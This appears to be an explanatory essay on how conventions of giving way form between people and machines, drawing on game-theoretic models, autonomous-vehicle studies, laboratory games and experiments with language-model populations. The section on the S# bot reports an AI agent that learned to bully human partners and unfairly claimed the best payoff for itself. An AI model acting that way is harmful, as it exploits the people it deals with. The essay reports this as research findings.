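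People's average payoff stays at 0.8 until machines reach a fifth of the population, because the overall chance of meeting a person or machine that insists does not change. When the machine share p is 0.1, a person loses 0.44 on average in an encounter with a machine but gains 0.94 in an encounter with another person, up from 0.8, because people insist less often. The model therefore predicts that pushy machines make people more considerate towards each other. Once machines exceed a fifth of the population, people always give way and their average payoff falls to 1 − p.

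If people can recognise the machines, their best reply is to stop for a machine every time and treat each other as before. They get nothing from encounters with machines and 0.8 from the rest, which averages 0.72 at p = 0.1. Recognising the machines therefore leaves people worse off. Each person avoids some clashes, but people now always yield to the machines and have no reason to become more considerate towards each other.

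This comparison depends on people having no convention of their own. Suppose instead that they follow first come, first served, which is worth 1 per encounter. When one party in ten is a machine (p = 0.1), people average 0.9 if they can recognise the machines and 0.7 if they cannot. Without recognition, a person who arrives first still does best to insist, because most other parties are people, but then clashes with any machine they meet. Recognition helps, but a person still gets nothing from an encounter with a machine that always insists. To do better, people would need a way to avoid the machine, such as a design that lets them choose their partners, or its owner would have to change it.

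Groups that can tell each other apart can also end up with an unequal convention when everyone adapts. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) had people play the hawk–dove game continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When everyone played as one population, they came close to the equilibrium in which everyone mixes the two actions. When the same people played as two separate populations, they moved towards a "very inequitable" outcome in which one side insists and the other gives way. All the players were human, so the experiment does not show which side would win if one were made up of machines.

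### Machines that always give way

Machines that always yield have the opposite effect. If people cannot recognise them, the other party insists with probability (1 − p)x, so people insist at the rate x = 0.2/(1 − p). This is about 22 per cent at p = 0.1 and reaches 100 per cent when machines make up four fifths of the population. Until then, people's average payoff stays at 0.8, because extra clashes with each other cancel out their gains from the machines. If people can recognise the machines, they go first whenever they meet one, and their overall average is 0.92 at p = 0.1. People therefore benefit more from yielding machines when they can recognise them, whereas recognition made insistent machines more harmful.

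*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) found the same tendency in simulations with 10,000 agents that copied more successful ones. In the hawk–dove game, adding agents that always yielded made the others yield less, because agents that insisted could exploit the ones that always yielded. But when agents gave little weight to payoffs, the effect reversed and yielding spread by imitation. So the prediction that people will exploit polite machines assumes that people notice the advantage and act on it.

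*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) contains the best-known version of this prediction. A good way to win the game of chicken is to convince the other side that you will never swerve, and cars designed to avoid risk cannot do this. Millard-Ball adds in Planetizen that pedestrians have an incentive to act unpredictably, since stepping into the street may be enough to slow the car. Cyclists can do much the same by riding in the middle of the lane.

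His argument depends on people knowing which cars will stop. Millard-Ball himself noted that pedestrians may be unable to tell automated cars from others while both are on the road, and may wait to be sure that a car has seen them, The Drive reports in *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. In *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) judged that models for controlling a vehicle's interactions with pedestrians, including game-theoretic ones like his, were "still in their infancy", partly because suitable data had only recently become available.

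*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) applies Millard-Ball's idea to a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can tell whether an approaching car is automated. An automated car always does best to stop, so the cyclist always rides across. With a human driver, the cyclist waits about 94 per cent of the time in equilibrium. In the paper's simulations, collisions become rarer as the share of automated cars rises, even though cyclists grow bolder.

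The paper then changes the rules so that the car has priority and a cyclist who crosses pays a fine of 15. In the new equilibrium, the cyclist waits and the car goes. The fine alone would not have this effect. It reduces the value of riding in front of a stopped car from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original value of 3 for waiting when the car also stops. The result changes because the paper also raises the value of waiting to 15, on the grounds that waiting is now correct, and makes it more rewarding for the car to go. The example therefore assumes that cyclists come to accept the new rule, which is much of what an account of the convention has to explain.

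Human drivers could exploit cautious cars too. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, models drivers who cut in wherever the gain in speed outweighs the risk. They know that an automated car will brake and assume that a human driver will not, so they cut into some gaps in front of automated cars that they would consider too small in front of a human driver. The resulting braking causes traffic jams and reduces the road's capacity. In the model, the problem is worst when about 45 per cent of cars are automated, because a lower share leaves fewer cars to exploit and a higher share leaves fewer human drivers to exploit them. Both assumptions about drivers' expectations are extreme, and real drivers who were less sure would probably distinguish less between automated and human-driven cars when cutting in.

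A machine can get stuck even if nobody is trying to take advantage of it. A robot in a dense crowd may find no safe way to move and stay where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *HiCrowd* (2026) develops one remedy, in which the robot follows people who are already moving through the crowd. This greatly reduced freezing in tests with data on real pedestrians and with a synthetic crowd. It is less clear how well such methods work in general. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations do not report how dense the simulated crowds were, so it is uncertain whether the robots could cope with denser ones.

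Robots that stop can also get in people's way. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), which deals with emergency evacuations, describes stopping on detecting a crowd as the industry's default. That is safe for a single robot, but a group of robots that stop in a narrow corridor obstruct the people trying to get out. Pulling over to the wall is only a partial fix, because without a recess to pull into, the robots still take up part of the corridor. In such a place, a robot may help people more by leaving quickly than by waiting for them to pass.

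### When machines meet each other

Hawks normally do worse as they become more common, because they meet and fight each other more often. Machines that always insist face the same limit if they treat each other as they treat people. Suppose that people recognise them and always stop. A machine then gets 2 from each encounter with a person and −4 from each encounter with another machine, for an average of 2 − 6p, where p is the share of its encounters that are with machines. At p = 0.2 the average falls to 0.8, the same as everyone got before the machines arrived, and at p = 1/3 it is zero. Long before p reaches 1/3, a company would have a good reason to make its machines less insistent.

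A fleet can avoid this cost if its machines communicate and take turns with each other. An encounter between two of them is then worth 1 to each on average, and a machine's overall average becomes 2 − p, which never falls below 1. The average payoffs at p = 0.1, when people have no convention of their own, are:

| | People | Machines that clash with each other | Machines that take turns with each other |
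|---|---|---|---|
| **People cannot recognise machines** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| **People can recognise machines** | 0.72 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

People's payoffs are the same whether or not the machines coordinate, so the machines' side keeps the whole gain.

Such coordination is technically plausible within one fleet, although the three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco show that it can fail. It is harder between rival companies. Millard-Ball warned in Planetizen that automated cars might cut in front of each other, because the other car would brake, and make congestion worse. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a protocol for who goes first. But in this model, if people recognise the machines and always stop for them, clashes between machines are the only drawback of insisting, and a common protocol would remove that too.

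## Laboratory encounters between people and machines

Researchers have had volunteers play against programs and robots, usually for small sums of money, to test whether people exploit polite machines and back down from pushy ones. People tend to take advantage of machines that give way, though less in Japan than in the United States. It is less clear that they back down from machines that insist.

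### Taking advantage of machines that give way

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 people played economic games with either another person or an AI. In one of the games, Trust, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each of them and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. The points are worth money.

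First players in the United States trusted an AI about as often as they trusted a person (78 and 74 per cent). Among second players, 75 per cent chose the even split when a person had trusted them, but only 34 per cent did so when an AI had. Most people predicted that the AI would cooperate, so low expectations do not explain the difference. People cooperated less with the AI only where this served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI.

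In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games, Trust and the prisoner's dilemma, with 600 people in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated, counting only second players in the Trust game.

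| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, United States** | 75 | 34 |
| **Trust game, Japan** | 66 | 56 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, United States** | 49 | 36 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, Japan** | 41 | 42 |

In Japan, the gap between human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance. This does not prove that Japanese players treat the two alike, but the difference between the countries in the Trust game is unlikely to be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

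According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), drivers who let other people through would refuse to do the same for a self-driving car. However, the experiments used economic games, and neither game in the table has the danger of chicken, where the worst outcome comes when neither player yields. In the Trust game, the second player already knows that the AI has cooperated, so taking all 100 points carries no risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a defector gets 30 points by defecting and none by cooperating, whereas insisting against a car that also insists leads to a collision. The results support Millard-Ball's view that people will feel free to push in front of a car that they know will stop, but they are not evidence that people will do so when the car might not stop.

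Given the results, Jurgis Karpus asked in the LMU Munich announcement whether designers should make self-driving cars less polite and more aggressive so that they are useful, if people will not let polite ones join from a side road. A company that answers yes has a reason to build assertive agents even if it does not want to take priority from anyone.

People's lack of concern for machines depends partly on who they think will benefit. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, went through the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment in the United States in which 899 people made 30 choices each between a more selfish and a more generous division of money. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what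 they told people about the machine's earnings:

| Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Human partner | 29.9 |
| Machine, with the money going to an uninvolved person | 24.3 |
| Machine, with the money going to its programmer | 23.5 |
| Machine, which keeps the money | 13.4 |
| Machine, with nobody receiving the money | 9.4 |
| Machine, with no information given | 14.5 |

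Most of the difference in how participants treated people and machines disappeared when somebody stood to gain from the machine's earnings. Participants who knew nothing about the earnings behaved almost exactly like those who knew that the money stayed with the machine. From this and a follow-up survey, von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form convenient beliefs about who benefits. On this evidence, pedestrians might be more considerate towards a taxi with a visible passenger than towards an empty one, although the company earns money from both. Karpus and colleagues told their players that the AI could earn points but didn't mention anyone who would receive them, so their American results may overstate how badly people would treat a car with someone inside.

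Conversation can remove the gap. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an AI or with another person. When they could talk to their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human. The most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, in which a player copies the partner's last move. Nobody used tit for tat against the AI, and 40 per cent of players cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those playing a human. Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit, so a talkative machine programmed to press its advantage might get more deference than a silent one, though the experiment did not test this.

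### When the machine insists

In the game of chicken, it is sensible to give way to an opponent that never does. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior*, examined whether people do so. They had university students play 150 rounds against a program, with each side steering a car towards the other on a screen. If one player rushed and the other avoided, the one who rushed gained 300 points and the one who avoided lost 300. If both avoided, neither gained anything, and if both rushed, each lost 1,000. With these payoffs, avoiding is the better choice when the program rushes more than 30 per cent of the time.

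For the first 50 rounds, the program tended to take turns. For the next 50, it rushed far more often, regardless of what the student had done before. A student who gave way in all 50 of those rounds would have lost 15,000 points at most. The students lost about 32,000 on average, which is possible only if they crashed in about half of the rounds or more. Many students kept rushing instead of learning to defer, even though the program hardly ever gave way. The sample was small, with 18 students in the analysis, and they lost only points when they crashed.

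The students' beliefs about their opponent also mattered. All of them played against the same program, but Kim and colleagues told some that their opponent was the experimenter in the next room. Those students took turns with the program about twice as often as those who knew it was a computer. People may be slower to reach a fair arrangement with a machine even when its behaviour would allow one.

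*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports a sign of deference in a much larger sample. In two studies with a total of 4,171 people, each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. All the partners were actually simple programs, and some defected in every round. People cooperated less with these partners as the rounds went on, but the decline was slower if they believed the partner was a bot. By the seventh round of the first study, they were cooperating more with a bot that always defected than with a supposed human who did the same.

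Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may accept selfishness from a machine that they would not accept from a person. Coaxing would probably stop once people saw that it did not work. Tolerance of selfish machines could last, which would make a machine-first convention easier to establish. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

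### A program that learned to bully

The programs in those experiments insisted or defected because their designers had made them do so. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, show that a program can also become assertive simply by looking for a high payoff. They used a game called the Block Dilemma, in which two players take turns picking from nine coloured blocks until each has three. A set counts if its blocks share a colour, share a shape or have nothing in common, and a player without a valid set loses money. The set of squares is worth the most. Over several rounds, the players can do one of the following:

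- take turns getting the squares, which pays best on average if both keep to the arrangement
- settle for a safer division in every round, in which both get a decent but smaller amount
- let one player have the squares every time, which the researchers call bullying

Twenty pairs of people played 15 rounds each. The ten pairs that could not communicate never took turns with the squares and mostly chose the safer division. Many of the ten pairs that could talk took turns. Pairs that could talk earned an average of $1.08 per player per round, compared with $0.67 for pairs that could not. In one pair, the first player realized that picking first made it possible to take the squares every time, and did so for three rounds in a row. The other player wondered aloud whether to retaliate and then did, which left both without a valid set. They alternated from the next round on.

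Pairs of bots running a learning algorithm called S# often took turns without any communication, which no pair of people managed. But they fell into bullying more often than people did, especially when they could not communicate. Both results arise because S# starts with a high aspiration for its earnings and considers only strategies that could meet it, so it tries either to take turns or to get the squares every time. It considers the safer division only after its aspiration has fallen. Bullying did not always last. In one pairing, a bot got the squares twice, the two bots fought for a round, and then they took turns for the remaining 12 rounds.

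The same algorithm then controlled a robot that played against 45 people. When the robot gave no signals, they cooperated in about a quarter of the rounds and often fought. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot announced its plans or showed emotions on its screen face. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could announce a plan, the robot unfairly proposed that it always get the squares, while people made that proposal in four. Across all the games, the robot earned $0.90 per round and its human partners earned $0.61, although the people always picked first.

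To find out whether people were reacting to the robot's appearance or its behaviour, Whiting and colleagues had ten more people play against a human assistant who secretly followed the algorithm's instructions. The results were much like those with the silent robot. There was significantly more fighting than between ordinary pairs of people, and participants earned about half as much as they would have with an ordinary human partner. With so few participants this is tentative, but it suggests a machine's conduct can cause conflict even when participants don't know a machine is involved. A company that asks only for high earnings could end up with an assertive agent.

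### A real vehicle that does not always stop

None of these games could physically hurt anyone, but in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Rakshit Soni and Charles Fox put people in the path of a real self-driving vehicle that sometimes kept going. They were testing a remedy for the freezing robot problem, in which the vehicle poses a small but believable risk of not yielding so that pedestrians cannot count on it to stop.

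The vehicle used a model called Sequential Chicken, which divides each party's path to the point where they would meet into boxes. On every turn, both parties choose at the same time between SLOW, which moves them one box, and FAST, which moves them two. If the vehicle is y boxes away and the pedestrian x, their choices take them to one of four new positions:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
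|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Vehicle FAST** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

Here v stands for the payoffs the two parties can expect from that position if both play as well as possible from then on. The model calculates these values backwards from the end of the encounter. It measures payoffs in seconds, so a crash counts as the delay a person would accept to avoid one. A crash means that both parties are in the last two boxes, numbered 1 and 0, at the same time, whether they collide or just come uncomfortably close.

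Suppose both are three boxes away. If both go FAST, they reach box 1 and crash. If both go SLOW, they reach box 2 and will then crash, because the model has no complete stop and every possible move takes both into the last two boxes. They avoid a crash only if one goes FAST and the other SLOW. Without a rule for who should do which, each slows down with a probability of about one half. Further away, the other party still has time to yield, so each is less likely to slow down on any one turn. Once one slows down and the other does not, the faster party goes first and both can speed up.

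This is a drawn-out version of the equilibrium at the skip in which each side insists at random. It describes two parties with no convention about who gives way. The vehicle's controller also used only the current positions, so it could not learn from earlier crossings that a particular pedestrian usually waited.

Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings. They knew that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to go first. A passenger held down a safety switch and could cut the vehicle's power at any moment by letting go. Of the 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive at about the same time. Some crossings produced more than one contested point. Pedestrians slowed down immediately in 26 per cent of the contested points and eventually went first in 57 per cent.

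The 57 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often people get their way with self-driving vehicles. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced more contested moments, but it also pushed the results towards an even split. The pattern of yielding is more informative. When the vehicle had not yet yielded, almost no pedestrians had slowed down four metres from the meeting point, but almost all had by the time they reached it. The Sequential Chicken model predicts this pattern closely, although people were more cautious in the last metre than it predicts. The model gives them an even chance of slowing down on each turn, but nearly all of them slowed down.

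In the best fit, the pedestrians behaved as if a crash, which meant being in the last two boxes with the vehicle, were no worse than a 3-second delay. The vehicle's controller treated a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay, and Soni and Fox expect people to value avoiding a real traffic collision at something like millions of seconds.

The set-up explains much of this. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. To match it, the volunteers had to take small steps from tile to tile, so they moved at less than a third of their usual pace. A collision would probably have done no harm, and they knew the passenger would stop the vehicle before it hit them. An emergency stop made the crossing count as failed, but that is a mild penalty. The passenger made three such stops, and all the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had deliberately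 been testing the safety system and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The figure also combines real contact with near misses, which are unpleasant but have little consequence.

The experiment therefore gives a rough measure of how bad a nearly harmless clash is. That may be relevant to a slow delivery robot, but not to a car in traffic. Soni and Fox also assumed that both sides had the same amount to lose. In an extension of the model in which one side is stronger, that side yields less often and the pedestrian yields as often as before, so the stronger side goes first more often. A heavy vehicle could therefore go first more often without making pedestrians more likely to yield.

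### When people can turn to each other

In some settings, people can avoid a selfish machine by dealing with someone else, and its presence may then affect how they treat each other. Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, studied this with 496 people in 120 groups. Each group formed a line of five positions, A to E, and players could exchange only with their neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 30 units that were worthless to them but worth money to any neighbour they gave them to. In some groups, a bot took one position and either gave to its neighbours in proportion to what they gave it or gave nothing. The players did not know a bot was present.

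A bot that held the middle position, C, and gave nothing made people more satisfied with the game. Their satisfaction averaged 1.10 on a seven-level scale, compared with 0.59 for people in the same positions when everyone was human. With nothing to gain from C, the players at B and D could concentrate on A and E, which left two pairs whose members gave to each other. People shared more as the game went on, and they did not end up significantly poorer even though the bot wasted its units.

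When the same kind of bot took position B, average satisfaction fell from 0.35 to −0.16. The player at A then had only the bot as a neighbour and received nothing, while D became more powerful because both C and E depended on it. Both changes in satisfaction only just passed a one-sided test of significance, so they need to be replicated. They do fit the researchers' prior theory that the harm done by a selfish agent depends on whether its neighbours have anyone else to turn to. People who meet such an agent on a narrow street have no one else.

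### How assistance systems affect courtesy between drivers

The clearest evidence that dealing with machines changes how people treat each other, an effect called spillover, comes from an experiment with small remote-controlled cars. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people drove towards each other from opposite ends of a single road, steering over the internet using a camera on their car. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75 per cent. In each of ten rounds, a driver could earn up to $1.50 for reaching the other end quickly, but got nothing after 30 seconds.

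In the main experiment, with 120 pairs, some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, some steered around it at the last moment and some did both. Half of the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which drivers were taking turns to give way:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual driving** | 5.3 | 24.7 |
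| **Automatic braking** | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| **Automatic steering** | 0 | 0 |
| **Automatic braking and steering** | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Each figure comes from 15 pairs and 150 rounds in total, so 5.3 per cent is eight rounds and 24.7 per cent is 37. A few pairs that fell into the habit could account for much of the difference. The effect of automatic steering is still striking because, without messages, it also cut the share of rounds in which just one driver gave way, from 34.6 to 4.7 per cent.

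Automatic steering partly explains why turn-taking disappeared here. If the cars swerve by themselves, driving straight ahead no longer risks a head-on crash, and a driver does at least as well by continuing as by giving way. Drivers with this system also earned more, $0.65 per round compared with $0.56 for manual drivers when both groups could send messages. The change in behavior could just be a sensible response to new incentives rather than a loss of good manners.

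The cars that both braked and steered are a better test. They stopped before swerving, which made the automatic manoeuvre so slow that taking turns would again have been the best strategy. Yet even with messages, drivers took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent when their cars only braked. They also used the messages much less than manual drivers. Shirado and colleagues argue that drivers stop seeing who gives way as a shared problem when a system decides it for them, but that a system which gives them more time to decide helps them to be considerate.

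Another 30 pairs switched between manual and automatic steering after five rounds. When manual drivers got automatic steering, they quickly stopped giving way to each other. When drivers lost it, they did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds. This suggests that courtesy is easier to lose than to recover, but only 15 pairs lost automatic steering, and five rounds leave little time to establish turn-taking. In the longer chicken game run by Kim and colleagues, turn-taking with the program partly recovered during the 50 rounds after the program returned to its fairer settings. The drivers might also have started giving way more often with more rounds.

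Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared physical cars with virtual ones in 120 pairs. The physical-car results were almost identical to those of the 2023 experiment. When people drove virtual cars manually, they took turns in 15.3 per cent of rounds without messages and 17.3 per cent with them, so messages helped much less than they did with physical cars. Virtual cars also crashed more often. Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking in every condition.

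In all these experiments, both drivers in a pair had the same system, so the results show what happens to courtesy between people when their cars take over, but not who gives way when a manual driver meets an automated car.

### Does the habit carry over to the next person?

The drivers kept the same partner throughout, but in the second half of Harrell and Traeger's experiment, everyone played ten more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner, who was another real participant. People who had just played with a supposed bot cooperated less with this new partner than people who had played with a supposed human, even when the two programs had behaved identically.

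In the first study, playing with a bot roughly halved the odds that someone would cooperate. However, those participants were more likely to doubt that the new partner was human, which could explain some of the difference. Harrell and Traeger therefore changed how they matched partners in the second study, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The odds of cooperating were still 26 per cent lower. Someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time would therefore cooperate about 43 per cent of the time.

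People felt less empathy for a partner they believed was a bot, and those who felt less empathy also cooperated less with the next person. Lower empathy accounts for part of the spillover in the statistical analysis. But the researchers did not vary empathy independently, so something else about the participants could explain the link.

A partner's behaviour also affected how people treated their next partner, about as strongly when the first was a bot as when it was supposedly human. People cooperated more with the new partner if the previous one had played tit for tat or had always cooperated. In the second study, these benefits faded by the middle of the ten rounds. The effect of a partner that had always defected took longer to appear, but it was reducing cooperation by the fourth round and lasted until the end. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a considerate machine has to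 keep behaving well for people to keep benefiting, while a selfish one can make people less cooperative even after they stop dealing with it.

Participants in these studies knew which partners were supposed to be bots, and still treated the next person worse. That is hard to reconcile with the simple hawk–dove model of machines that always insist, in which people who can recognise the machines go on treating each other as before. The model may still be right about encounters at the skip, because the prisoner's dilemma rewards selfishness more consistently than the hawk–dove game does. But the model leaves out the possibility that people bring the mood or habits of one encounter into the next.

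### From ten rounds to a convention

A convention depends on what people expect of strangers, and these experiments gave such expectations little chance to form. Players in the Trust game each met one partner once. The drivers met the same partner ten times, so two people could develop a habit but could not spread it to anyone else. The students and pedestrians met a machine many times, but the experiments had no equivalent of the shared record in adaptive play, through which one person's bad experience affects what the next person does.

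The low stakes also bias the results, because people in a safe laboratory can be expected to stand up to machines that they would wait for on a road. If the penalty for a clash at the skip were 4 instead of 10, the cyclist should stop only if they expect the car to insist more than half the time, instead of more than a fifth. The students who kept crashing into an aggressive program might soon learn to give way to an aggressive car. Laboratory behaviour may be a better guide to how people respond to a light robot on a pavement.

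Researchers cannot simply make the encounters more dangerous. Soni and Fox had to guarantee that their vehicle would never hit anyone, and the volunteers knew it. Virtual reality allows collisions that hurt nobody, but earlier virtual experiments with the same model also produced crash costs well below what one would expect in real life.

Short experiments can reveal more about how a convention might begin. Ellison's results imply that the early habits of a large population can persist for a very long time, so people's behavior in their first few encounters with a machine matters. If Americans start out more willing than Japanese people to exploit a yielding machine, different customs could develop around identical cars in the two countries. First reactions may also have changed since these experiments. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in the summer of 2021 and their American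 data earlier still, before ChatGPT made talking to an AI an ordinary experience. Repeating the Trust game with players who use AI every day would show whether Americans still treat it so differently from a person.

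## Experiments on groups forming conventions

Researchers study how conventions form among strangers by putting together groups of twenty or more, repeatedly pairing the members at random, and seeing whether everyone ends up doing the same thing. Most of these experiments use names, because it doesn't matter which name a group picks as long as its members agree. Groups of people and groups of language models both settle on shared names, and a determined minority can sometimes replace them. In a 2026 experiment that mixed people with AI agents, the agents' way of describing things took over once the agents were a large majority. These results apply only partly to the street, because a cyclist who always waits loses something, while nobody in these games loses by adopting someone else's word.

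### The naming game

Luc Steels developed the original naming game to test the idea that a language can organise itself, and Baronchelli and others simplified it in 2006, according to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*. Each player keeps a list of words for the same object, which is empty at the start. *The influence of social status and network structure on consensus building* gives the rules:

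1. Chance picks two players, a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a word from their own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener does not have the word, the listener adds it.
4. If the listener already has it, both players delete all their other words.

Suppose Ann and Ben both say "blip" while Cara and Dev both say "tock". Ann says "blip" to Cara, who now knows both words. If Cara next hears "blip" from Ben, she deletes "tock", and Dev is the only one still using "tock". A word with a small lead gets more of these confirmations, so the lead grows until the whole group uses one word, although nobody intended this.

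In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had people play a version of this game. Two players saw a picture of the same face and each gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and paid a penalty if they did not (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *The name game*, 2015). Each then moved on to a new partner. Players could not see what the rest of the group was doing and had no reason to care, yet whole groups came to use a single name. The experiment is the laboratory counterpart of Oberlin's telephone habit and shows that people can arrive at a convention through pairwise contact alone.

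### How large a minority has to be

Centola then wanted to find the smallest committed minority that could change a group's convention, as the University of Pennsylvania reported in *Team shows how 'spontaneous' social norms emerge* (2015). In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who pushed a different one.

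In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and an average of 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and adoption of the new name reached between 72 and 100 per cent in each. In one matched pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one but spread in the other because of a single extra confederate.

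A rough calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Centola and colleagues found that their players behaved much as if each remembered about 12 encounters and chose the name most likely to match. Suppose a fifth of the group always uses the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. The other players prefer the new name only if they met it in at least seven of their last 12 encounters. If they toss a coin when the count is six, about 1 per cent of them use the new name at first. This makes the name slightly more common, but the share of ordinary players using it levels off below 2 per cent. When the committed share is a quarter, about 3 per cent switch at first, which is enough to make more players switch, and this continues until everybody has switched. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of large populations, the critical mass approaches 24.3 per cent.

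The researchers stress that the critical mass is not always a quarter. Players with shorter memories are easier to tip, because a short run of unusual encounters is more likely to dominate what they remember. Players biased towards the old name are harder to tip, though in the simulations this raises the critical mass only slightly. Earlier work had put the critical mass between 10 and 40 per cent. Because the experiment had only ten groups, it is better evidence that a tipping point exists than of where it lies.

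### Groups made up of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the game without people. In a typical run, 24 copies of the same language model chose among ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention that it belonged to a group. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, and groups of each model settled on a shared letter. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so within about 15 rounds.

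The groups favoured some letters over others, even when single agents showed no preference. For example, a fresh Llama 3.1 agent offered only Q and M picks each about half the time. After a match it almost always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. But an agent that has played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, picks M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the reverse history picks Q only 45 per cent of the time, when without a bias the two figures would be equal. By the third encounter, M is slightly ahead overall, and the group turns that small lead into a convention. A company that tested its agents one at a time would miss this kind of bias.

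The bias also affects how easily a minority can overturn a convention. A group needs a larger committed minority to abandon the letter it tends to favour than to abandon the other letter. The critical mass, or share of committed agents needed, ranged from 2 per cent in Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent in Llama 2, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the letter they favoured less without any committed agents. Researchers would therefore need to test the particular model and convention before applying the human figure of a quarter to machines that learn from one another.

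### Were the models repeating what they had read?

Language models learn from text that includes the research on conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing published results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setting resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation keeps only the matched word after a success, which makes further agreement on that word trivial.

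In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that agreement within pairs does not produce agreement across a group. If every pair kept its first successful word, as the models recommend when asked, the group would end up with many words. When questioned further, all the models took the game to involve two players, though a model following a remembered script for groups should have identified it as a group game. Such a script also would not explain why committed minorities succeed, or why Llama 3.1 sometimes drops a working convention.

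These are good arguments against simple recitation, but the models' training data could still influence each choice they make. Barrie and Törnberg note that the same problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, investigated the dispute with a benchmark called SILICA. It ran twelve open models, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, through the naming game and four other classic experiments. Conventions formed in ten of the twelve. In six, the group agreed as early as the benchmark could detect, after 50 encounters. Bin Tareaf kept full records for five of those six, and in all five the first 20 encounters were all matches. This looked like retrieval from memory without any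 negotiation.

But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the groups had settled on the first one. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the same five models needed between 75 and 129 encounters to agree. They still converged on the same name as before, so the agents shared a preference for the name itself as well as a habit of picking the first one listed. Groups of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long as before and failed to agree in one run out of three. Without a shared order, the agents had to adjust to each other, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had argued, but they still agreed much faster than the simple naming game predicts because they started out so alike.

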